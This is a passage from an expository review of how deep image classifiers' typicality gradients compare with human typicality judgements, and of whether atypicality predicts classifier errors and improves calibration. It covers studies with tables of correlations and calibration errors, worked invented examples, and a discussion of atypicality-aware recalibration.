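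A good fit after such adjustment shows only that the activations contain information that predicts human judgements, as with the fitted variances discussed earlier. Even perfect recovery depends on the right model being among the candidates, which is unlikely when the data come from people.

A researcher comparing the three theories on mugs can reduce these problems before collecting any ratings. They can first keep the activations fixed and choose pictures for which the theories make different predictions, such as exaggerated mugs and mugs that fall between two clusters. They can then simulate ratings from each theory to check whether the planned number of pictures and raters is enough to identify the right theory.

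## How closely model typicality matches human typicality

A network can have a stable typicality gradient that barely resembles the human one. To compare them, researchers score pictures with the network, collect people's typicality judgements and correlate the two rankings. Published results range from fairly strong agreement to almost none, and much of the variation seems to depend on what researchers had the network rank.

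### The first test on photographs

Lake and colleagues had some reason to expect a poor match between model and human typicality. In laboratory studies, people who learn to sort items into two categories tend to notice what separates the categories, and they form weaker prototypes than people who learn to predict missing features. Classifiers also learn only to predict labels. But an ImageNet classifier learns a thousand categories, and they suggested that a thousand prototypes might be easier to learn than a separate rule for each of the 499,500 pairs of categories.

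The researchers tested OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Each network scored the 16 new photographs in each of eight categories, and the researchers compared its ranking with the average ratings of 30 people. They also built a baseline without a deep network, which counted how often each of 1,000 simple local patterns occurred in a picture and used a linear classifier for each category, trained on ImageNet pictures.

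| Category | Three networks averaged | GoogLeNet | AlexNet | OverFeat | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Banana | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Table lamp | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Envelope | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Bathtub | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
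| Pillow | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Teapot | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

These are rank correlations between people's typicality ratings and the network's confidence in the correct category. The human ratings had a split-half reliability of 0.92, which puts the noise ceiling at about 0.98. OverFeat and AlexNet, which were not trained to predict typicality, reached just over two-thirds of that ceiling.

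The low baseline shows that a large collection of labelled pictures alone isn't enough to match human typicality. The deep networks did better, but they were also far more accurate classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show why. Lake and colleagues point out that there was no equally accurate classifier of a different kind to compare them with.

Logits matched human typicality about as well as confidence did, with means of 0.65 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.69 for GoogLeNet. Penalising a picture for resembling other categories therefore brought no clear benefit. This is only a weak test of contrast, because training on labels already lowers a category's logit for pictures of other things.

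Another reason Vidal Pino and colleagues gave for rejecting the logit as a typicality score is that small changes to a picture can alter its logit drastically. Two nearly identical pictures of a mug could then get very different scores. Lake and colleagues argued that such manipulated pictures must be rare among real photographs, because classifiers work well on new ones. The objection is more serious if someone might tamper with the pictures.

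Lake and colleagues also gave the photographs a prototype score at each hidden layer of OverFeat and AlexNet, using cosine similarity to the class mean. Agreement with human ratings rose steadily with depth, perhaps partly because early layers are sensitive to where an object is in the picture. At the last hidden layer, the mean correlation was 0.67 for both networks, the same as for the classifier's confidence, so it made little difference here which measure was used.

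### Disagreements over teapots, bananas and pillows

All three networks did worst on teapots, and Lake and colleagues don't explain why. The low scores may be partly due to chance. With only 16 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the combined correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.25 to 0.68, which includes values close to the average for the other categories. The three networks ranked the same photographs against the same ratings, so their low scores aren't independent evidence that teapots are unusual. Without teapots, GoogLeNet's mean rises to 0.72, level with OverFeat's.

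The results for bananas fit the suspicion that people compare pictures with an ideal. OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly as the spotless yellow bananas that people preferred. People also favoured standard white envelopes more strongly than the network did. But the correlation for bananas was 0.82, one of OverFeat's highest, so an ideal can affect a few pictures without changing most of the ranking.

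The training set is the more likely cause of the mismatch for pillows. OverFeat scored decorative pillows of the kind found on couches above plain rectangular ones for beds, but people thought the bed pillows were the better examples. Lake and colleagues noticed that ImageNet's training pictures include surprisingly few bed pillows, so the network's ranking may accurately reflect the pillows it trained on. When typicality scores are used to find doubtful inputs, a low score could therefore mean either that an object is a poor example of its category or that the training set contained few objects like it.

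Some of the largest disagreements occurred when the network chose the wrong category. It labelled a red bathtub a dining table and a blue coffee mug a bucket, so its confidence in the correct category was low, although people had no difficulty identifying either object.

### Kinds within broad categories

In *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) found much weaker agreement. They compared kinds within 27 categories, such as robins and penguins among birds. They measured human typicality by production frequency, which was the share of 250 people who named a kind when given 30 seconds to list members of its category.

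Vemuri and colleagues collected photographs of each kind from Google Images and replaced most backgrounds with plain white. For each kind, they averaged a network's activation vectors over six to eleven photographs. They then averaged the results across all the kinds in a category to get its prototype, and scored each kind by its cosine similarity to that prototype. They did the same with language models, using vectors for names such as "robin" instead of pictures.

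| Model | What it represented | Mean correlation over 27 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Pictures | 0.015 |
| ResNet-50 | Pictures | 0.037 |
| VGG-19 | Pictures | 0.109 |
| AlexNet | Pictures | 0.140 |
| ViT-Huge | Pictures | 0.146 |
| CLIP | Pictures | 0.265 |
| CLIP | Names | 0.412 |
| XLNet | Names | 0.094 |
| GloVe | Names | 0.421 |
| MiniLM | Names | 0.429 |

The table shows a selection of the paper's results, which cover 14 vision networks, with means from 0.015 to 0.146, and 11 language models, with means from 0.094 to 0.429. Averaging the rows in the paper's tables gives 0.074 for vision and 0.334 for language, but the averages in its text are lower, at 0.0365 and 0.259.

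ViT-Huge's mean correlation of 0.146 is small but probably not due to chance. Its correlations had a standard deviation of 0.166 across the 27 categories, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.03. Inception-v3's mean correlation of 0.015 is indistinguishable from zero.

The correlation between model and human typicality can vary widely with the choice of photographs. In a pilot with VGG-19, averaging several photographs of each kind of bird gave a correlation of 0.242. When Vemuri and colleagues instead picked one photograph per bird at random, repeating this 100 times, the correlations ranged from −0.247 to 0.469, with a mean of 0.094. A researcher with only one photograph of each bird could have concluded that the network matches people moderately well or that it tends to reverse their ranking.

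An earlier study of VGG-19, *Typicality Gradients in Computer Vision Models* (Upadhyay, Mittal and Varma, 2022), compared several ways of scoring how typical each kind of bird is. Similarity to the average of all the birds matched human typicality best, ahead of similarity to the most typical bird. According to Vemuri and colleagues, even that correlation was only 0.32 and not statistically significant.

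The picture vectors of CLIP, which learns from captions, matched human typicality better than those of any network trained on ImageNet labels. But CLIP also trained on far more pictures, so the captions may not be the reason. Vemuri and colleagues also scored each bird by how well CLIP matched its pictures to the word "bird", but this gave a mean of only 0.095. Joining the picture and name vectors gave 0.413, almost the same as names alone.

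The highest correlation, 0.4995, came from combining AlexNet's scores with MiniLM's. However, Vemuri and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each category and measured the fit on the same kinds they had used to set the weights. Adding a second score can't worsen such a fit, and because its weight can be negative, even a useless score would improve the fit a little. The rise from 0.43 to 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that pictures add anything to the names.

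### Reasons for the gap

Both studies tested AlexNet, and its mean correlation with human typicality fell from 0.67 to 0.14. The formula is unlikely to explain the drop, since cosine similarity to the class mean also gave 0.67 on Lake's photographs. But the studies differ in several other ways.

A third study falls between them. In *Improved classification accuracy in deep vision models does not come with better predictions*, Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2024) tested 26 networks on the best–worst choices from sets of five photographs that Inbar and Golan later used. The choices cover 1,500 category names, but the networks trained on only a thousand, so at least a third of the names weren't in their training.

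| Study | What the network ranked | Human measure | Backgrounds | Had the network trained on the category? | Highest correlation for one network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | Photographs | Goodness ratings | Kept | Yes | 0.69 |
| Günther and colleagues (2024) | Photographs | Best–worst choice | Kept | For some names | 0.40 |
| Vemuri and colleagues | Kinds | Production frequency | Mostly removed | Usually only on some of its kinds | 0.15 |

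**Human measure.** Production frequency depends partly on how familiar a word is, which pictures don't show. Rarely listed members differ by only a few mentions, so their order is partly due to chance. These problems must lower the correlations somewhat, but probably not from 0.67 to 0.14. The two sets of human typicality scores, from Rosch and from Stoinski and colleagues, correlate at 0.74. If switching measures reduced a network's correlation by a similar proportion, 0.67 would fall to about 0.50. Language models also reached 0.43 on the same data, so the human ranking is not just noise, though their success may rest partly on word familiarity.

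Vemuri and colleagues replaced most backgrounds with white, unlike most of the photographs the networks trained on. They kept the backgrounds in six categories, including trees and weather, where the object was hard to separate from them. If removing backgrounds were the main problem, pictures should have been most useful in those six. But when AlexNet and MiniLM were combined, pictures contributed most for weather, which kept its backgrounds, and for kitchen utensils, which lost them. This gives little support to that explanation, though it rests on only two categories and a fitted weight for each.

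The study by Günther and colleagues suggests that training on the category matters, because agreement fell to 0.40 even though the task was still to rank photographs that people had judged directly. The comparison is rough. The 0.40 is the best result from all the layers of 26 networks, which raises the figure. But it also appears to come from a single correlation over all 7,500 photographs, which lowers it because each photograph's human score is relative to the other four in its set.

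ImageNet's labels train a network to treat all mugs alike but to tell kinds of bird apart. A bird's distance from the network's average for birds may therefore depend on colour, pose or texture, which matter little to how typical a bird it is.

In *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) selected the features that best predicted human similarity judgements for animals, fruits, vegetables, furniture and means of transport. Each category needed a different set, whereas an ordinary distance uses the same features for every category. In earlier work they cite, using human judgements to select just 20% of the features in VGG-19's penultimate layer raised the explained variance in new similarity judgements of animals from 61% to 75%. The network therefore contains useful information about animals but doesn't weight it as people do.

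Most of the gap between model and human typicality probably arises because studies rank kinds rather than individual photographs, and because they use a category that the network never learned as a single class. These two causes are hard to separate in existing studies. A researcher could do so by training one network with a single "bird" label and another with a label for each kind of bird, then comparing both with people's ratings of how good an example of a bird each of the same photographs shows. Repeating the test with the backgrounds removed would show whether backgrounds also contribute.

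### Agreement among 42 networks

Filus and Domańska (2025), in *What is the doggest dog?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about broad categories. They examined 42 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. For basic-level categories such as bird and fish, they used three methods to find each network's prototypes (its best examples) and "anti-prototypes" (its worst). One method's result depends on a random starting point, so the code that their institute, IITiS, released in 2024 runs it 500 times for every network and category.

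*What is the doggest dog?* reports that the networks shared much of their typicality structure with each other, and that it largely matched human judgements. These networks had also learned the kinds of bird and fish separately, so this result seems to conflict with the near-zero correlations in Vemuri's study.

The methods focus on the most and least typical examples, which may explain part of the difference. In a category of ten kinds, a network's typicality ranking could match the human ranking for the two most typical and two least typical kinds but reverse the six in between. Comparing only those four kinds would show perfect agreement, but the rank correlation over all ten would be about 0.58.

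Agreement among the networks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 42 were trained on ImageNet. If ImageNet has few pictures of bed pillows, every network may treat bed pillows as atypical, regardless of architecture.

### Better classifiers are not closer to people

GoogLeNet was the best classifier in Lake's study but did not match people's typicality ratings any better than the other networks did. In the ImageNet competition, ensembles of GoogLeNet networks left the correct label out of their top five guesses for 6.7% of pictures, compared with 16.4% for ensembles of AlexNet networks.

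Later studies also found that newer or more accurate networks don't necessarily match human typicality better. In Vemuri's results, AlexNet, from 2012, matches it nearly as well as the much newer ViT-Huge. Among the 26 networks that Günther and colleagues tested, DarkNet-53 had the highest correlation with human typicality ratings (0.400), followed by VGG-M-2048 (0.392), which was much less accurate on ImageNet (62.9% versus 76.5%). Across the study's three sets of ratings, which covered typicality and two kinds of similarity, accuracy had no significant effect on agreement with people.

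Günther and colleagues speculate that recent gains in accuracy come from telling very similar categories apart, which doesn't require a network to capture broader resemblances. Whatever the cause, a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have a more human-like typicality gradient.

### Judgements within and between categories

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, measured similarity instead of typicality, but their results help to explain why agreement varies. They collected a dataset called Levels, in which 473 people saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The pictures came in three arrangements:

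- Fine-grained: all three from the same category
- Class boundary: two from one category and one from another
- Coarse-grained: three from broadly different categories

The fine-grained arrangement comes closest to testing typicality, since the odd one out of three mugs is often the least typical. But it can't show whether that mug would also be atypical among a hundred others.

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how often each network picked the same picture as the majority of five people. Random guessing would match the majority a third of the time. The human ceiling is how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four.

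| Arrangement | Lowest network | Highest network | Human ceiling | After retraining on human similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 36.1% | 57.4% | 61.9% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine-grained | 46.0% | 62.9% | 65.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% | 93.7% | 89.2% | Up to 93.2% |

ViT-B, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, has the lowest scores in the first two rows. It barely beat guessing on coarse-grained judgements, but got about 39% of the way from chance to the human ceiling on fine-grained ones. Inbar and Golan's best model got about as far (37%) when it predicted the best and worst of five photographs.

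Classifiers did very well at class boundaries, as their training would suggest. The larger classifier, ViT-L, scored highest there and exceeded the human ceiling, which is possible because a majority choice is less noisy than one person's answer. A model can evidently learn where a category ends without organizing the category's members, or relating it to other categories, the way humans do.

The coarse-grained result is also consistent with the poor results for kinds. In ViT-B, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits, probably because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. If the network arranges kinds of animal by texture and background, an average over many kinds is unlikely to be a sensible prototype.

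### Retraining on human similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to give networks a more human structure. They started with SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and fitted a linear transformation of its activations to millions of human odd-one-out choices. The transformation raised SigLIP's agreement with people on such choices from 44.2% to 61.7%, near the ceiling of 66.7%.

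The researchers used this adjusted network as a teacher for other networks. They grouped ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters based on the teacher's activations, then made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher estimated the probability that each of the three possible pairs was the most similar. The researchers then trained the other networks to match those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

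Coarse-grained agreement improved the most. Fine-grained agreement improved for most networks but stayed below the human ceiling, perhaps partly because the original odd-one-out choices involved only one photograph of each kind of object. People never compared two mugs, so the data don't directly show which mug is the better example.

Retraining also strengthened the correlation between a network's uncertainty about a triplet and how long people took to answer. Before retraining, this correlation was only 0.05 to 0.16 for fine-grained triplets. It increased for all three arrangements and reached about 0.5 for coarse-grained triplets.

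The retrained networks also became more accurate. Accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. Human-like structure can therefore help a classifier, but here it came from human judgements, so these results don't show that ordinary training would produce it.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take both pictures and text as input. Many can answer questions about a picture, so researchers can ask them directly for typicality judgements, without using their activations.

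*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which several vision-language models, including GPT-4o, rated the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks. The researchers used a scaling program to turn the ratings into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated and stretched it to match a map based on human ratings. The average correlation between matching dimensions was 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.75 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.54 for distances between ResNet-50's activations. ResNet-50 was weakest on how red or green a rock looked, with a correlation of 0.009, compared with 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

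Sanders and colleagues then used each map in an exemplar model to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten types. The map from GPT-4o explained 89.5% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 83.5% for the map from human ratings and 55.0% for the map from ResNet-50. The human map was probably noisy, because most pairs of rocks had only one or two ratings.

These results make it plausible that vision-language models could also reproduce typicality, since exemplar models derive typicality from similarity. But the study collected no typicality ratings. The comparison with ResNet-50 is also slightly uneven, because the vision-language models compared two pictures side by side, while ResNet-50 processed each one alone.

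Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as, or slightly better than, the stronger vision networks on Levels, but much worse than the retrained ones.

The most recent study, *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* (Durovic, Mur and colleagues, 2026), measured how quickly people judged whether a word matched the action in a briefly shown photograph. The actions were biking, cooking, dressing, eating and golf. People confirmed a match faster when CLIP's activation vector for the photograph was closer to the average vector for that action, or to CLIP's vector for the word. They rejected a wrong word more slowly when the photograph was closer to that word's category. Rosch's experiments also found that both typicality and contrast with other categories affected performance.

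Distance to the word predicted response times better for matches, and distance to the average picture predicted them better for mismatches. A smaller CLIP model and a network trained only on pictures showed similar but weaker effects. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the variation in response times CLIP accounts for.

Matching pictures to words worked in Durovic and colleagues' study but failed in Vemuri and colleagues' study, where the mean correlation was 0.095. Durovic and colleagues compared photographs of the same action, while Vemuri and colleagues compared kinds within a broad category. CLIP may be much better at measuring how clearly a photograph shows biking than how typical a penguin is of birds.

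There seems to be no published test of whether current multimodal models rank photographs by typicality as people do. Such a test should use new photographs and new ratings. A model trained on text about Rosch's work could rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin without using the pictures, but that text would not help it rank photographs of 16 unfamiliar teapots.

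## Testing whether atypicality predicts a classifier's errors

The prediction that a low typicality score signals errors has two parts. First, among held-out images of a category, the error rate rises as typicality falls. Second, typicality helps predict errors even when the network's confidence is known. The first can be true without the second because atypical images also tend to get lower confidence, which requires no extra computation.

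### Procedure

As in the comparison with human ratings, picking the best of many scores afterwards would inflate the result, so the researcher fixes the score before looking at the errors:

1. Choose the layer, the score and the number of groups in advance.
2. Score each held-out image against the category the network predicted.
3. Rank the images within each predicted category, divide them into equal groups such as fifths, and compare the groups' error rates.
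4. Repeat the comparison within narrow bands of confidence.
5. Test whether adding atypicality to confidence predicts errors better on fresh images.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) is a good example of how to divide the data. Gogulapati used 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to train the network and 2,000 to choose the best stage of training. He used three separate sets of 1,000 to compute the class means, fit a formula for combining scores, and set the thresholds for accepting an answer. The 10,000 test images were kept for the final evaluation.

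Step 2 uses the predicted category because using the true one would make the test nearly circular. A classifier that roughly picks the nearest class mean makes an error when an image lies closer to another mean than to its own, so misclassified images would be far from their true category almost by definition. Human typicality ratings don't have this problem because they don't come from the network's activations.

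### An invented example

Suppose a network labels 2,000 held-out images, each with 95% to 97% confidence. A researcher splits them into a typical half and an atypical half, and the average confidence is 96% in both.

| Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical half | 96% | 98% | −2 points |
| Atypical half | 96% | 92% | +4 points |
| All | 96% | 95% | +1 point |

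The atypical half contains 80 errors and the typical half only 20. The network is overconfident by 4 points on the atypical half and underconfident by 2 on the typical half. These gaps partly cancel, so someone who looked only at confidence would see a gap of 1 point and conclude that the network was almost perfectly calibrated.

With 1,000 images in each half, the standard error of the six-point difference in accuracy is about one point, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 100 images in each half, the standard error would be about three points, and a difference of eight errors to two could well be due to chance.

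The usual measure of calibration has the same limitation. Expected calibration error sorts images into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. Here that gives 1 point. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) propose a version that also sorts images by how close they are to other images. If the typical half has the closer neighbours, this version gives (2 + 4)/2, or 3 points. They prove that their version is never smaller than the ordinary measure.

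### Category difficulty and wrong labels

The same numbers could arise without any typicality gradient. Suppose the typical half were all bananas, with a 2% error rate, and the atypical half were all teapots, with an 8% error rate. Atypicality would then predict errors overall, even if it didn't predict them within either class.

This worry is realistic because Shin and Kim found that categories whose activations varied more after the leading directions were removed also had higher error rates, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.64 across networks. Ranking images within each category, as in step 3, removes differences in overall spread but not in difficulty, so the error rates should also be compared within categories.

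Wrong labels can bias the result in either direction. If someone has labelled a photograph of a bucket "mug" and the network answers "bucket", the researcher will count a correct answer as an error. This false error strengthens the measured relationship between atypicality and error if the researcher rates typicality against the label, because the image is a very atypical mug. It weakens the relationship if the researcher uses the predicted category instead, because the image is a typical bucket.

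People should therefore check the labels without seeing the network's answers or scores. They should check a sample of the correct answers as well as the errors, because removing bad labels only from the errors would make the network look better than it is.

### Regression and error detection

Logistic regression can test the second part of the prediction using all the images at once:

log-odds of an error = b₀ + b₁ × (log-odds of confidence) + b₂ × atypicality + a term for each category.

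A positive b₂ means that the classifier makes more errors on atypical images than on typical images of the same category that it classifies with equal confidence. In the invented example, coding the typical half as 0 and the atypical half as 1 gives a b₂ of about 1.45, ignoring categories. This is the natural logarithm of 4.26, the ratio of the odds of an error in the atypical half (8/92) to those in the typical half (2/98).

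AUROC is the usual measure of how well a score detects errors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, scoring images only by which half they belong to gives an AUROC of 0.66, whereas confidence hardly varies, so it should give little more than 0.5.

The gain would be much smaller over a whole test set. Most errors have lower confidence than most correct answers, so confidence already orders most pairs of an error and a correct answer correctly. Atypicality can therefore noticeably correct a network's confidence while barely improving its ranking of errors.

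### Confidence and atypicality together

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the fullest test of the relationship. They start by sorting predictions into four quadrants, illustrated here with their own examples.

| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Reliable: a golden retriever | Extrapolation: a toy hog |
| Low confidence | Ambiguous: a picture that could be a hog or a comic book | Untrustworthy: an origami hog |

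Confidence alone can't separate the two columns. The golden retriever and the toy hog get similar confidence scores, although the network was trained on many pictures like the first and few like the second.

They used the atypicality score described earlier, which is high when an image is rare even in the category it fits best. For ordinary image classification, they tested three sizes of ResNet on ImageNet and a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested two language models and networks trained on unbalanced image collections. The next table shows the image networks' expected calibration error, in percentage points, for each fifth of the test images.

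| Network and images | Most typical | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 14.2 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 37.1 |

As images became more atypical, accuracy fell and calibration worsened almost steadily. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the miscalibration was in the most atypical fifth of images. Replacing the Gaussian score with the average distance to the five nearest training images gave a similar pattern.

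The table doesn't show whether atypicality helps predict errors once confidence is known, because the more atypical fifths also contain more low-confidence images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore divided the images by both atypicality and confidence. Among images in the same confidence range, the networks were less accurate and more overconfident on the atypical ones, as in the invented example.

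However, their groups mix images from all the categories, so some of the difference could come from difficult categories with widely spread activations. The published comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of atypicality.

For the unbalanced collections, they grouped images by how rare the category was in training. ResNeXt-50, trained on a version of ImageNet with many pictures of some categories and few of others, classified 71.6% of images correctly in the most common fifth of categories and 11.3% in the rarest fifth. Its calibration error rose from 1.9 to 32.4 points. The effect is large, but it concerns how many training images a category has, so an ordinary mug would count as atypical here if the training set contained few mugs.

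### A matched test on 504 networks

Xiong and colleagues more carefully compared images classified with equal confidence, using 504 networks trained on ImageNet. They used penultimate-layer activations to measure each image's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours among the validation images, and split the images into five groups by this distance. They then matched images from the groups with the smallest and largest distances so that confidence was about the same in both samples.

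The two samples differed significantly in accuracy in more than 80% of the networks, or 72% after a strict correction for testing so many networks. Most networks were less accurate on images from the sparse regions. Among the more accurate networks, transformers had a larger gap than convolutional ones.

Overfitting may explain part of this. In sparse regions, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on training images than on validation images, compared with only 0.6 points in dense regions. A network can memorise an atypical training image without learning anything that helps it classify other atypical images, though the confidence it learned from that image may carry over to them.

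Matching rules out confidence as the explanation, but not category difficulty. The nearest neighbours could also come from any category, so this measure would count an image on the crowded border between mugs and buckets as typical.

### The theorem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that overconfidence rises with atypicality in a simple model. Each input x is a list of d numbers, drawn independently from a standard bell curve. There are two labels, 1 and −1, and the probability of label 1 is

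σ(β · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here β is a list of true weights, which logistic regression estimates from n examples. An input's atypicality is |x|²/2, which grows with its distance from the centre of the cloud. The theorem assumes that β is short, that d is a small fixed fraction of n, and that n is large. Under these assumptions, if the inputs are divided into equal groups by atypicality, the average overconfidence is never negative and rises from each group to the next more atypical one.

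An invented case with a single number shows the mechanism. Suppose the true weight is 0.5, but the regression overestimates it as 0.6.

| Input | Confidence | True probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 62.2% | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 76.9% | 73.1% | 3.7 points |
| 8 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 1.0 point |

The same error in the weight changes the probability more at a score of 2 than at a score of 1. At a score of 8 the change is smaller again, because both probabilities are close to 100%. This is why the theorem requires small weights. The main step of the proof applies to scores between −1 and 1, which correspond to confidence of at most 73%. Image classifiers are often more than 95% confident.

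The theorem supports the experiments less than it first appears to, because accuracy rises with atypicality in its setting, whereas accuracy on images fell. The theorem assumes that inputs with either label come from a single cloud, whose centre lies exactly where the two labels are equally likely, so the most typical input is also the most ambiguous.

The theorem also does not compare equally confident inputs. It calculates overconfidence from confidence alone, so the atypical groups are more overconfident because their confidence is higher. The evidence for the second part of the prediction is therefore experimental.

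### Correcting confidence by atypicality

The standard way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before softmax. The penguin in the earlier example had logits of 2, 1.5 and 0 and a confidence of 57%. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and lowers the confidence to 47%. The classifier's answer stays the same because the order of the logits doesn't change.

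When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group, the more atypical groups needed higher ones. They turned this into a method called atypicality-aware recalibration, which gives category y the score

(c₀ + c₁a + c₂a²) × log P(y) + S(y).

P(y) is the network's original probability for category y, a is the image's atypicality, and S(y) is a fixed correction for that category. Softmax then turns the scores into new probabilities. On ImageNet the method has 1,003 parameters: three for atypicality and one for each category. They fitted these on half of the test images and evaluated the method on the other half, over ten random splits.

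Expected calibration error in the most atypical fifth, again in percentage points, changed as follows:

| Network and images | Uncorrected | One temperature | With atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 8.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 14.2 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

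In most rows, a single temperature produced more than half of the improvement, and on CIFAR-100 atypicality added nothing. But a single temperature can worsen calibration on typical images. For ResNet-18, it raised the calibration error on the most typical fifth of images from 1.7 to 3.1 points, while the error with the atypicality-aware method was 1.6.

The category corrections can also change the network's answers. For the ResNeXt-50 trained on unbalanced data, they raised accuracy from 11.3% to 31.8% in the rarest fifth of categories and lowered it from 71.6% to 62.7% in the most common fifth. Average accuracy over the five groups rose from about 44% to 50%.

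Later work has applied the idea to other tasks. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) varies the temperature with the estimated density of each input in 3D object detection. *CaliPPer* (2026) corrects models that predict what immune receptors bind to, and its gains increased with distance from the training data. For one type of receptor, the correlation between gain and distance was 0.94, and predictions for the nearest inputs hardly changed.

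Atypicality can also improve prediction sets, which are lists of categories meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. For a ResNet-50 with a target of 95%, two standard methods met the target on average but missed it for atypical or low-confidence images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divided the images into 36 groups, using six levels of confidence and six of atypicality, and fitted a separate threshold to each group. The lists then included the right category more often where they had previously missed the target. The average list shrank from 21.3 to 15.6 categories with one method but grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with the other.

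### Skin lesions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then tested whether using atypicality could reduce differences in classifiers' performance between groups of people. They used Fitzpatrick17k, which contains 16,577 clinical photographs of skin conditions, most of them annotated with a skin tone from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and trained new final layers to distinguish nine types of condition.

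They compared atypicality-aware recalibration, which did not use the skin-tone annotations, with temperature scaling that used either a single temperature or a separate one for each group of skin tones. Atypicality-aware recalibration gave every group at least 69% accuracy, while neither kind of temperature scaling gave any group more than 63%. Its worst calibration error for any group was 7.2 points, close to the best group's 6.2 points under temperature scaling.

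The accuracy result probably comes more from the category corrections than from atypicality. Temperature scaling can't change the network's answers, so its 63% is the network's original accuracy. About 66% of the photographs in the whole collection show inflammatory conditions, so always answering "inflammatory" would be right about that often across the collection. A method that can shift answers towards common categories could easily improve on 63% by doing so. Running the recalibration with the category corrections but without the atypicality terms would show how much atypicality contributes.

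The calibration result is harder to explain in this way. The separate temperatures may have done poorly because some groups had few images to fit them on. There were 555 images for the two darkest skin tones and 131 for unknown tones, compared with 1,950 for the two lightest.

### Images that people find atypical

The atypicality score measures how far an image is from the training data, and this may have little to do with human typicality. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduce the score with Rosch's work and the example of a penguin, but they don't compare it with people's ratings. People find bed pillows typical, but bed pillows are rare in ImageNet, so errors on them would count as errors on atypical images by the network's score and as errors on typical images by people's ratings.

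Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016), in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, instead relied on human judgement. They tested five ImageNet networks on images of aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas that people had confirmed as abnormal but could still categorise correctly. For comparison, they also used new images that looked typical and ImageNet's own validation images. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

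| Network | ImageNet validation | New typical images | Atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.1 | 49.5 | 75.0 |
| OverFeat | 35.1 | 45.4 | 75.6 |
| Caffe | 39.4 | 51.9 | 77.1 |
| VGG-16 | 30.9 | 44.0 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 30.5 | 43.7 | 76.4 |

Error rates were 25 to 34 percentage points higher on the atypical images than on the new typical ones. VGG-19 was more accurate than AlexNet on typical images but slightly less accurate on atypical ones.

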